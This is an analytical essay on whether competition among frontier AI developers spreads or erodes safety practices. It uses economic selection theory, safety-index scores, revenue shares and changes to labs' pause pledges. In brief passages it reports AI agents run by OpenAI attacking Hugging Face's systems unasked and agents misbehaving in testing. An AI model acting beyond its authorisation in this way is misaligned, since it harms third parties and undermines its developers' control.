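# Market selection among AI developers: whether safety practices survive competition and shared shocks

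## What market selection is and what would count as selecting for safety

Market selection is change in an industry that happens because some firms grow or survive while others shrink or fail. Economists have used the idea since the mid-twentieth century to explain why firms tend to be reasonably good at making money, even when the people running them cannot explain how they do it. The idea applies to any trait in which firms differ. Among AI companies, one such trait is how much each does to keep its models from causing harm, which matters to people far outside the industry.

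Safety practices at a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, can include testing a new model for days or months before release, guarding it against theft, monitoring how customers use it, and holding it back. These practices take time and money. It is an open question whether competition among developers tends to spread them or remove them.

### The argument from survival

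*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) argues that managers facing uncertainty cannot choose the most profitable action, as the textbook firm does, because each action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. Alchian therefore looked at firms' results and ignored their motives. In this account, firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning or luck produced the profits.

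He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can predict where the traffic will be, even though no traveller planned a route. Onlookers would probably call the drivers who got through wise and foresighted.

The test is also relative, because a firm earns profits by being better than its actual competitors. Alchian compared this to a race in which the prize goes to the fastest runner "even if all the competitors loaf". If customers could see exactly how safe each AI model was and cared about nothing else, competition would favour the safest developer in the market, but that developer could still be careless.

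Two other economists took the argument further, as Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, recount. Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that where firms actively compete, and given enough time, only those that have come close to the best possible position will earn enough to stay. An economist could then predict the industry as if every firm knew how to maximise its long-run profit. Milton Friedman concluded in 1953 that profit maximisation "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival", so economists could go on assuming it. Alchian had claimed less: a market can only pick from the behaviour that somebody has tried. (Later theorists also found conditions under which even hard competition fails to leave the best firms standing.)

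All three were writing about profit, and their reasoning doesn't imply that survivors are good at anything else. Fiercer competition should spread a safety practice that raises a developer's profits and more thoroughly remove one that lowers them. So the strong version of the argument gives no reason to expect either safety or carelessness until someone has established which is more profitable.

### Three requirements

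Selection needs three things, and for safety practices they come to this:

1. Developers differ in their safety practices.
2. The difference affects how fast they grow or whether they survive.
3. The difference persists, or other developers copy it.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies natural selection to AI systems and uses the biologists' names for the same conditions (variation, differential fitness and retention). Alchian treated innovation as the economic counterpart of mutation, positive profits as that of natural selection, and imitation as that of heredity.

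Of these, imitation is the loosest fit. Alchian argued that firms that cannot tell why a rival succeeded copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and often copy it badly. A developer that admires a careful rival's growth might copy its release schedule but not its testing.

A market selects for safety when developers with stronger safety practices grow because of those practices, and the practices last or spread as the developers grow. Each of these conditions can fail separately. If every developer runs the same safety tests, buyers cannot use the tests to choose between them, however much they care about safety. If a careful developer grows because its model writes the best code, its safety practices did not cause the growth, and the next good coding model may come from a careless developer. A developer can also win customers with a reputation for safety while weakening the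 pledges that earned it that reputation.

### Selection and adaptation

Adaptation is a change in what a surviving firm does, not in which firms survive. If two labs split a market equally, and one tests each model for six months before release while the other tests for two, the average testing time across customers is four months.

Average testing time can fall to two months through either selection or adaptation. It happens through selection if the careful lab goes bankrupt and its customers move to the other lab, even though neither lab changed its procedures. It happens through adaptation if the careful lab sees the bankruptcy coming, cuts its testing to two months and keeps its customers, so that both labs stay in business.

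The outcome for customers is the same, but adaptation may be easier to reverse than selection. A lab that cut its testing still employs people who know how to do more of it, and might return to six months if its rival had to do the same. After a bankruptcy, somebody has to rebuild that capacity. Researchers need to track entries and exits to detect selection, and the written policies of surviving labs to detect adaptation.

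Alchian saw the same problem with asking firms directly. Suppose wages rise and every businessman truthfully tells a researcher that he does not adjust his workforce. Firms that use less labour per unit of capital still have lower costs, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labour. Observers may then believe that the survivors adapted when, in Alchian's phrase, "the environment has adopted them". Similarly, safety teams could truthfully report in a survey that competition had not changed their work, even as the industry's average level of testing fell.

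In practice the two processes reinforce each other, since firms adapt in large part because they fear failing. The distinction still matters because people who argue about competition and AI safety are often talking about different processes.

### Shared and firm-specific shocks

Firms also rise and fall because conditions around them change. A shared shock is an event that changes costs, demand or rules for all developers at once, such as a jump in the price of computing power or a new law on testing. Economists usually call it a common or aggregate shock. A firm-specific shock, such as a failed training run or the loss of a research team, affects only one developer.

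A shared shock can hurt some developers more than others. Exposure is how strongly a given shared shock affects a given developer's finances, and it can decide who survives. If someone moves the petrol to a different road, Alchian's stranded travellers drive on and the successful ones stop, though nobody has changed route. Similarly, a careful AI developer that rents its chips on short contracts could fail when computing prices rise. Its testing would not have caused the failure, but someone who saw only the failure might conclude that care does not help a developer survive.

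A shock to one developer can become a shock to all of them. In 2026 a swarm of AI agents run by OpenAI attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without being asked to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) urged every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it, and noted that milder ones had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic, the rival developer he runs. If customers, investors and legislators take the same view, OpenAI's accident changes conditions for every developer.

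### Why AI developers are a hard case

Alchian's example had thousands of travellers, but there are very few frontier developers. Soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew near the frontier, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could build models at or near it. By September 2026 one commentator, Alberto, thought that two American companies dominated progress (*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). With so few firms, a single failure can shift the whole industry's average, and it is very hard to tell luck from merit. A handful of large firms may also be able to hurt one another directly. *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (Schaffer, 1989) showed that a firm with market power can outlast its rivals through spite, by giving up some of its own profit to reduce theirs by more.

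The second difficulty is that developers have spent heavily before earning profits. According to Blume and Easley, losses drive a firm out when it uses up its retained earnings or when investors stop giving it money. Outside capital matters a great deal in AI. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised $20 billion in a single funding round and that Anthropic has filed draft papers for a public share offering. Profits have only just begun to appear. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, credits Anthropic with two profitable quarters in a row.

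Until profits are large and steady, which developers survive depends largely on what investors expect. Blume and Easley point out that investors with mistaken expectations can finance firms that a well-informed market would not, and that the survival of those firms then depends on how their backers fare. Investors who underestimate the risk of an accident could keep a careless developer in business for years, and investors who overestimate what customers will pay for safety could also sustain a careful one.

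The third difficulty, which seems to me the most serious for the case for the market, is that much of the possible harm would fall on people who never bought anything.

Economists call such harm an externality because the firm does not pay for it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. The fault endangered drivers, who could have chosen another car, and also pedestrians, who had no say. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, most of which would presumably fall on people with no connection to the developer. Unless courts or regulators make the developer pay for such damage, it gains little by preventing it. Even paying customers can judge a complex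 model's safety no better than airline passengers can judge the flight software.

### Race to the bottom, race to the top

A race to the bottom is competition that weakens safety practices. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that careful development takes longer. The delay puts a company at a disadvantage if the first to deploy gains a lasting lead, for instance because customers find it hard to switch or because the leader gets first claim on scarce chips and researchers. Each developer then has a reason to trim its testing, and all of them can end up taking more risk than any of them wanted. This can happen even if no company can win outright, because staying slightly ahead is valuable enough to compete for.

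This argument is mostly about adaptation, and it depends on the first-mover advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that latecomers can learn from a leader's research and mistakes, and that in some industries they do better. If being first is worth little, developers gain little by cutting corners to get there.

Hendrycks's pessimism relies more on selection. He is mainly concerned with AI agents, but in his account companies do much of the selecting. Companies that let AI systems make more decisions with fewer constraints outcompete cautious ones, and companies with less capable designs copy more capable ones. He presents the detailed sequence as a speculative scenario, so it explains how cautious companies could lose but doesn't measure how often they do.

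A race to the top is competition that spreads safety practices. The older argument for it, which Askell and colleagues also set out, comes from the economics of product safety. If buyers know how safe a product is and prefer safer ones, they will avoid a dangerous product or pay less for it. Its maker also risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Careful firms should therefore gain business.

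In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes showing by example that responsible practices are possible and then using "market-like forces" to get rivals to follow, which is closer to imitation than to selection. His main example is hiring. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few people have done this. Amodei is an interested party, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. The mechanism is still plausible, because skilled researchers are scarce and rivals can hear their reasons directly.

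Amodei grants that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real", and that a leading company has more influence to improve other companies' practices but also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead makes rivals race in capability as well as in safety, which does more harm than good if the "top" they are racing towards is still inadequate. He also suspects that some recruits cite a practice to fit in, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters.

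The two races can happen at the same time. Practices that recruits or customers can see might spread while slow ones they can't see decline, so an overall judgment about "safety" may miss changes in both directions.

The first step in judging whether the market selects for safety is to establish whether developers differ in how safe they are, whether business is moving towards the safer ones, and whether those stay safe as they grow. The next is to look for the cause by asking whether investing in safety is profitable for a developer and whether being first is more profitable. AI's commercial record is short, so part of the answer has to come from industries with longer ones. Shared shocks also have to be considered, because a rise in computing costs, a new law or a rival's accident can change which developers survive for reasons unrelated to how careful they are. All of this has to be settled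 before anyone can say how much a developer's survival reveals about its quality, and which rules would make safer practices the more profitable ones.

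## Measuring whether business is moving to safer developers and whether they stay safe

Selection can move business to safer developers while adaptation makes individual developers less safe, or the reverse. An industry's average safety combines the two effects, so it doesn't show how large each one is. Economists had the same problem with productivity. *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001), by Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan, examines how much of the productivity growth in American manufacturing came from factories that improved, and how much came from output moving to factories that were already more productive. Their method works for any trait that someone can score, including safety, but the results are only as reliable as the scores.

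### Splitting a change in the average

Give each developer a market share, s, and a safety score, q. The industry's average, Q, is the sum of each developer's share times its score. If 0 marks the start of a period, 1 marks the end and Δ stands for the change between them, then:

ΔQ = Σ s₀Δq + Σ Δs(q₀ − Q₀) + Σ ΔsΔq + Σ s₁(q₁ − Q₀) − Σ s₀(q₀ − Q₀)

The first three sums cover developers in business at both dates, the fourth covers those that entered in between, and the last covers those that left. In words:

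- The within-firm term (the first sum) is each developer's change in score times its old share. It gives the change in the average if no customer had moved, so it measures adaptation.
- The between-firm term (the second) is each developer's change in share times the distance of its old score from the old average. It is positive when business moves to developers that were already safer than average.
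- The cross term (the third) multiplies the change in share by the change in score. It is negative when the developers that grow are the ones getting worse.
- Entry and exit (the last two) raise the average when a newcomer is safer than the old average, or when a developer that leaves was less safe than it.

In the earlier example, two labs have equal market shares, and one tests each model for six months while the other tests for two. If the careful lab goes bankrupt, the exit term is minus one month. The between-firm term is also minus one month, because the other lab, which was below the average, doubles its share. If the careful lab instead cuts its testing to two months, the within-firm term accounts for the whole two-month fall in the average.

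Now suppose the careful lab grows from half the market to three quarters while cutting its testing from six months to four. The shift in business toward that lab adds a month to the average (between), and its shorter testing takes a month off (within). The average loses another half month because the lab gaining customers is also the one cutting its testing (cross). Overall, the average falls from four months to three and a half, even though customers are moving to the more careful lab.

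The between-firm, entry and exit terms measure the effect of selection but don't identify its cause, since customers may have moved for reasons unrelated to safety.

### The AI Safety Index

The fullest recent series of safety scores is the Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly AI Safety Index, whose fourth edition is *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators for each company, mostly from public documents, and send the companies a survey. Seven outside reviewers then grade the companies. The reviewers include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Oxford governance researcher Robert Trager and Sneha Revanur, who runs the campaign group Encode.

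The indicators fall into six domains:

- Risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous capabilities, both by the company and by outsiders.
- Current harms, which covers results on safety benchmarks, protection of users and the company's record of incidents.
- Safety frameworks, the published policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards.
- Existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities.
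- Governance and accountability, mainly company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing, which runs from technical documentation to lobbying.

Each reviewer grades the domains that match their expertise, using the American scale from A+ (4.3) to F (0). Reviewers decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. A company's domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

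The table adds the scores from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* and *AI Safety Index Summer 2025*.

| Developer | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change since winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
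| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | – |

OpenAI's Summer 2026 grade is a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the running text. The C is correct on the index's own scale, where a C+ starts at 2.3, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports a C. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03, which was enough to lower its grade from a C+ to a C.

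Developers clearly differ, which is the first condition for selection, but most of the difference is between the top three and everyone else. OpenAI trails Anthropic by 0.38 and leads xAI by 1.63. No developer has scored above a C+ in any of these three editions, so even if every customer moved to the best-scoring developer, they would be using one rated C+ at best.

Seven of the eight companies in both recent editions of the index scored lower in the later one. The eight companies' simple average, which ignores market share, fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Including Mistral lowers the Summer 2026 average to 1.27, but this further drop is an artefact of when Mistral was added to the index. It joined the index in 2026 but had entered the market years earlier, so applying the formula to index members would wrongly record an entry effect.

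### Anthropic and OpenAI in the first half of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI are the natural pair to test because both score near the top and much business moved between them in 2026.

Anthropic's revenue is unusually well documented. The company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, with the American securities regulator on 26 October. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), the prospectus reports revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025 and $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026. An auditor must check the annual figures in such a filing, but not the half-year ones. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives revenue of $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion for the second, which together match the prospectus's half-year total after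 rounding.

OpenAI's figures are less firm. The company told investors that its revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Outlook Business' *OpenAI Trails Anthropic In Q2 Revenue As Growth Slows And Losses Deepen*.

Revenue is a better weight than profit here, because a large non-cash charge can make a developer look close to failure. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, also gives a net loss of $80.7 billion. About $72 billion of that loss is a non-cash charge that arose because Anthropic's valuation went up. The operating loss was $693 million.

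The calculation starts from the first quarter of 2026 so that both companies' revenue covers the same three months. Starting from the end of 2025 would probably make the shift look bigger, because Anthropic took in about $3.4 billion in the whole second half of that year, less than in the first quarter of 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of their joint revenue, first quarter | 45.2% | 54.8% |
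| Share of their joint revenue, second quarter | 63.4% | 36.6% |
| Score, Winter 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 |
| Score, Summer 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 |

The average score, weighted by revenue, rose from 2.473 to 2.521, or by 0.048. The terms are:

- Within: 0.452 × (−0.01) + 0.548 × (−0.03) = −0.021.
- Between: with only two firms, this reduces to the shift in share times the old gap in scores, so 0.182 × 0.36 = +0.066.
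- Cross: 0.182 × (−0.01) + (−0.182) × (−0.03) = +0.004, because the company that shrank also lost more of its score.

The two main terms have opposite signs because business moved towards the developer with the better score while both developers' scores fell. A common variant of the method avoids the cross term by averaging the first and last values, and it gives almost the same results, +0.067 and −0.019.

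The within-firm term deserves less trust than the other term because it is too small to mean anything. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers a company's grade from B to B−, the company's overall score falls by 0.01. Anthropic's score fell by that amount, and OpenAI's fell by as much as three such changes would produce.

The between-firm term is more robust. Anthropic outscored OpenAI in all three editions, and the shift in revenue is large. A known problem with the revenue figures also has little effect on the term. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warns that Anthropic reports revenue gross, before deducting its partners' cut, which inflates its figures relative to those of companies that report net. If this practice overstates Anthropic's revenue by a quarter in both periods, correcting for it lowers Anthropic's share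 to 40% and then 58%, but the shift is still 18 percentage points, so the between-firm term stays at +0.066.

The effect is also small. Even if every OpenAI customer had moved to Anthropic, the average could have risen by at most 0.36, the gap between the two companies' scores, which is about one step on the grading scale.

Including more developers could easily reverse the result. Outlook Business also reports that some firms moved part of their work to cheaper AI systems from China. The three Chinese developers in the index score between 0.47 and 0.88. If a developer with Alibaba Cloud's score had grown from zero to 4% of the combined revenue, it would have cancelled the gain from customers choosing Anthropic over OpenAI.

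Business seems to have followed the quality of the models rather than safety, both when Anthropic grew and when it later struggled. The *Wall Street Journal* attributed Anthropic's growth to its coding product, Claude Code, and OpenAI's trouble partly to slower growth at ChatGPT. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi writes that the company struggled relative to OpenAI and others in those months because customers disliked several of its models, one had awkward rules on data retention, and OpenAI's new model was impressive.

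### The same calculation by domain

An overall score can stay the same while its parts change a lot, so the next table repeats the calculation for each domain, with letter grades converted to numbers. Letter grades are less precise than scores because each covers a range of about 0.3, so only the larger figures are worth attention.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Within | Between | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
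| Risk assessment | B to C+ | B to C+ | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Current harms | C+ to B− | C− to C | +0.35 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Safety frameworks | C+ to B− | C+ to C+ | +0.18 | 0 | +0.07 |
| Existential safety | D to D+ | D to D+ | +0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | B− to B | C+ to C | −0.03 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Information sharing | A− to B+ | B to B− | −0.35 | +0.13 | −0.02 |

The between-firm term is never negative, because OpenAI never started with a better letter grade than Anthropic. In half the domains it is zero, because the two companies started with the same grade and a customer's choice between them made no difference to average safety. Anthropic started ahead in current harms, governance and openness.

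The within-firm changes nearly cancel out, so the overall figure makes them look much smaller than they are. The biggest is in risk assessment, where both companies dropped from B to C+. For readers mainly concerned with whether developers test their models properly, that fall outweighs everything else in the table, and customers moving between these two companies could not have offset it. The reviewers complained that no company ran controlled trials of how much its current flagship model helps people do harm, and that almost none had an independent check of its safety evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after a period of broad use inside the company.

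### How four developers changed their pause pledges

A pause pledge is a promise to stop development or release if safeguards fall short, whatever rivals do. It matters more than most safety practices to an argument about competition because it commits a developer to falling behind rivals when that would hurt its business. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped such pledges.

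The best-known case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Its first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause whenever its models' capabilities outran its ability to follow its own safety procedures. One of the index's reviewers said version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced a unilateral pause with "consideration" of one, depending on competitors. Under version 3.2, from April, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by comparing its models' capabilities and safeguards with those of its rivals. If that comparison plays a major role in the decision, it needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

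OpenAI changed its policy earlier. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, barred it from releasing a model whose risk was above "medium" with safeguards in place, and from further developing a model whose risk was above "high". Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, still provides for halting development at the most dangerous level of capability, but it allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers release. If OpenAI does this, it must acknowledge the change publicly, show that the change does not raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developers'.

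The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, provided for pausing release or development, or taking extra precautions, if a model reached a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready. The index's reviewers judged that later versions had in effect voided this provision. In version 3.1, from 17 April 2026, an external release goes ahead once the "appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not name a single body to make this decision.

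The July 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework called for stopping development of a model that posed a critical risk Meta could not mitigate. Under its replacement, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework of 7 April 2026, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides, and can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. The reviewers also objected that Meta's board has no power over deployment.

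OpenAI made its change eight months before the Winter 2025 edition came out, so it can't explain any later movement in scores. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all published their current versions between the two editions.

The Future of Life Institute's grades barely reflect any of this. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B− in the same edition in which a reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Between the winter and summer editions, Meta's rose from D+ to C−, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. This is probably because the domain covers the whole document. Anthropic's policy now has more detailed definitions and risk tiers, regular published risk reports and outside reviews of them, and the reviewers gave it credit for those. If a framework becomes more thorough but less binding, averaging the two changes hides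 that it has become less binding.

The decomposition gives a different result if a developer scores 1 for having a pledge that holds whatever rivals do, and 0 otherwise. At the end of 2025, Anthropic scored 1 and OpenAI, whose pledge already depended on rivals, scored 0. By mid-2026 both scored 0. With the same revenue shares, the between-firm term is +0.18, because business moved to Anthropic, which had the pledge at the start. The within-firm term is −0.45, because Anthropic then dropped it. The cross term is −0.18, which cancels the between-firm gain. Overall, the share of the two companies' revenue going to a developer with an unconditional pledge fell from 45% to zero.

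All of that loss came from adaptation. No developer went out of business, and the one that gave up its pledge was growing faster than its rival.

Serious arguments support the new wording. If a careless developer already sells an equally dangerous model, a careful developer that holds its own back prevents little harm and loses customers to the careless one. An unconditional pledge also has little value if the company would certainly break it under pressure, and an honest conditional promise may be worth more than an unconditional one that nobody believes. OpenAI's clause at least requires the company to stay ahead of the rivals whose behaviour it cites.

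This reasoning becomes a problem when every leading developer follows it. The index's reviewers noted that strict application of these frameworks now depends on competitors doing the same, and called this an incentive for a collective race to the bottom. Each developer's safeguards then depend partly on the least careful developer with a comparable model, whatever that developer's market share. A careless company could therefore weaken the whole industry's commitments without taking any customers from its competitors, and a measure of selection would not detect this.

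A developer can also act cautiously after loosening its pledges. OpenAI paused work on some new models in 2026 after its AI agents misbehaved in testing, even though its framework had become more flexible. A developer that drops an unconditional pledge mainly loses the ability to assure outsiders in advance that it will stop.

Anthropic's prospectus, published after the index stopped collecting evidence, adds a little about how growth may affect the company. In Thezvi's reading, Anthropic says it will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but slow down only if the whole industry does, and it claims it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own research. According to the prospectus, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the general power to elect a majority of the board, while a single share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters.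 Thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The index gave Anthropic a B for governance, the company's second-best grade, before outsiders could examine these terms in a public filing.

### Where the measurements can mislead

A company's score on the index depends on disclosure as well as safety. The Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company with poor practices from one that keeps good practices private, and that it can't check companies' own claims. Completing the Institute's survey is also one of the indicators. For example, xAI's score fell by 0.52 in Summer 2026, when it skipped the survey for the first time. Its grade for current harms had been F in winter and didn't change. Most of the fall came from governance (D to F) and information sharing (C to D), two domains where a company's grade depends heavily on what it publishes. xAI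 certainly disclosed less after those six months, and it may also have become less safe.

Dropping information sharing would not change the order of the top two, Anthropic and OpenAI. Based on letter grades, both would fall by a little over 0.1, leaving a gap of about 0.4 between them.

The criteria also change between editions. The Summer 2026 edition kept 35 indicators and added two under current harms, on how companies respond to serious incidents and on military use. It also added a reviewer. The lower scores seem unstable. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and fell to 0.47 within a year, and its safety is unlikely to have changed that much.

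Some criteria in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reflect the Institute's own campaigns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. A company could decline to sign it and still run excellent safety tests. The short version of the report also states that the index exists to put reputational pressure on companies. That is a reasonable aim, but it gives companies a reason to improve the documents the reviewers read, so scores could rise without safety practices improving.

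Developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers that define a trained model, could also object that the index favors practices designed for companies that run their models on their own servers. Anyone can download and retrain an open model, so its developer can't monitor every user or withdraw access. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral are known for open models, and they hold four of the five lowest places. But an open developer can still test a model before release, publish a safety framework and protect whistleblowers, and the reviewers marked Mistral down for lacking a framework and for weak benchmark results. If open release makes some safeguards impossible, that may also be a real difference in safety that a fair index should record.

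Weighting developers by revenue also has defects. OpenAI subsidises a large number of people who use ChatGPT without paying, and its revenue share leaves them out. If developers were weighted by users, OpenAI would count for much more and the shift towards Anthropic would probably be smaller. Companies can download open models for free, so an open model's influence may be unrelated to its developer's sales. Revenue also leaves out harm done by models that have no customers, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them.

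Luck can also distort results from so few developers. Foster and her colleagues had census records for thousands of factories, so one factory's good year hardly mattered, but among nine developers, one popular coding tool can determine whether the between-firm term is positive or negative. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a few purchasing decisions could look like a market-wide shift.

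The average may be the wrong measure to watch, because it gives a developer with 3% of the revenue only 3% of the weight. That weighting makes sense for productivity, since an unproductive factory mostly wastes its own resources, but a serious accident at a small AI developer could harm people who have never dealt with it. The lowest scores matter more than the average for this kind of harm, and the lowest score among the eight companies in both editions fell from 0.98 to 0.47.

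## Testing whether safety pays the developer that invests in it

Anthropic scored higher on safety than OpenAI in early 2026 and took business from it. Anthropic's coding product was probably the reason, and its safety practices may have helped, made no difference or held it back. To find out which, we need to compare what a practice earns a developer with what it costs.

### The private test

A developer that cares only about profit will keep a safety practice, with no law requiring it, if:

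added sales + avoided liability + cheaper capital + easier hiring > direct cost + cost of delay

Avoided liability is the developer's own share of the harm the practice prevents. Direct cost includes staff, computing power and security. The cost of delay is the business a developer loses by releasing a model later than it could have, and depends on the size of the first-mover advantage. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* gives investors a similar list of ways safety can affect a developer's accounts: legal liability, tighter regulation, security costs, slower releases and lost trust among business customers.

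Suppose a security measure costs $40 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm from 2% to 1%. Expected harm falls by 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million a year, so the net gain to society is $60 million a year. But if the developer would bear only a fifth of the harm, its expected losses fall by only $20 million a year, which is less than the measure costs, so it declines to adopt it.

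Liability alone would justify the measure only if the developer bore at least 40% of the harm. Otherwise, the missing $20 million has to come from sales, capital and hiring.

Twenty million dollars isn't much for a large developer. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German share analysis. At the 11% adjusted operating margin that thezvi cites for the quarter, earning $20 million in profit takes about $180 million in sales, which is less than 0.3% of a year's revenue at that pace. Lowering the interest rate on $20 billion of debt by a tenth of a percentage point would save the same amount in a year.

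Delaying a release can cost far more than the safety measure itself. Anthropic was taking in about $1.3 billion a week, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Most sales would only be postponed by a late release. But if Anthropic permanently lost a tenth of one week's revenue, that would be $130 million, over three times the direct cost of the measure in the example.

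A profit-seeking developer should therefore be more willing to spend money than time on safety. This fits what happened in 2026, when developers added detail to their safety frameworks but loosened the pledges that could delay a release.

The example also assumes that the probabilities are known, but there is no long record of $10 billion AI accidents from which to estimate them. If managers believe the measure cuts the chance from 0.2% to 0.1%, they will expect it to prevent only $10 million of harm a year and will think it wasteful even if they would have to pay for all of the harm. The people making the estimate may also want to release the model.

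### Why developers bear so little of the harm

A developer can't pay more in damages than it is worth. At the end of November 2026 the stock market valued Anthropic at about $1.42 trillion, so it could pay for a $10 billion accident many times over. If an accident would do $10 trillion of harm, a measure that cuts its yearly chance from 0.02% to 0.01% prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year. But if the measure costs $400 million a year, the developer would decline it, because its own expected loss would fall by only $142 million even if courts would take everything it was worth. Liability therefore gives the weakest incentive, relative to the harm, for the worst accidents.

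Insurance could help with accidents that insurers can afford to cover, because they would charge careless developers more. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned prospective investors that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* also reports that the company expects it could face lawsuits over harm from its models and may not have adequate insurance.

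An accident at one developer also does some commercial damage to its competitors. According to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could hurt its own business through public backlash and new rules. A developer that prevents an accident therefore also protects its rivals, without being paid for it. Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, would pay more under stricter liability, doesn't think liability alone can ensure safety.

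### Capital, hiring and sales

Cheaper capital is the least convincing of the four benefits on the evidence so far. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to pay less for its shares, which would make capital more expensive.

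Investors also don't seem to have punished Anthropic for loosening its commitments. itbb points out in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* that a public safety grade for the company fell to 1.7 in October 2025, and that its value then rose by more than $900 billion. In February 2026, the month it dropped its unconditional pause pledge, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. Investors may have cared about the pledge but cared much more about growth. They have little reason to price in the risk that AI kills everyone, since, as thezvi remarks, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case.

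Hiring is a more plausible benefit, since Amodei describes recruits who chose Anthropic for its practices. But the benefit lasts only while recruits believe in those practices. The State of AI describes a researcher named Coxon who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and soon left. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving.

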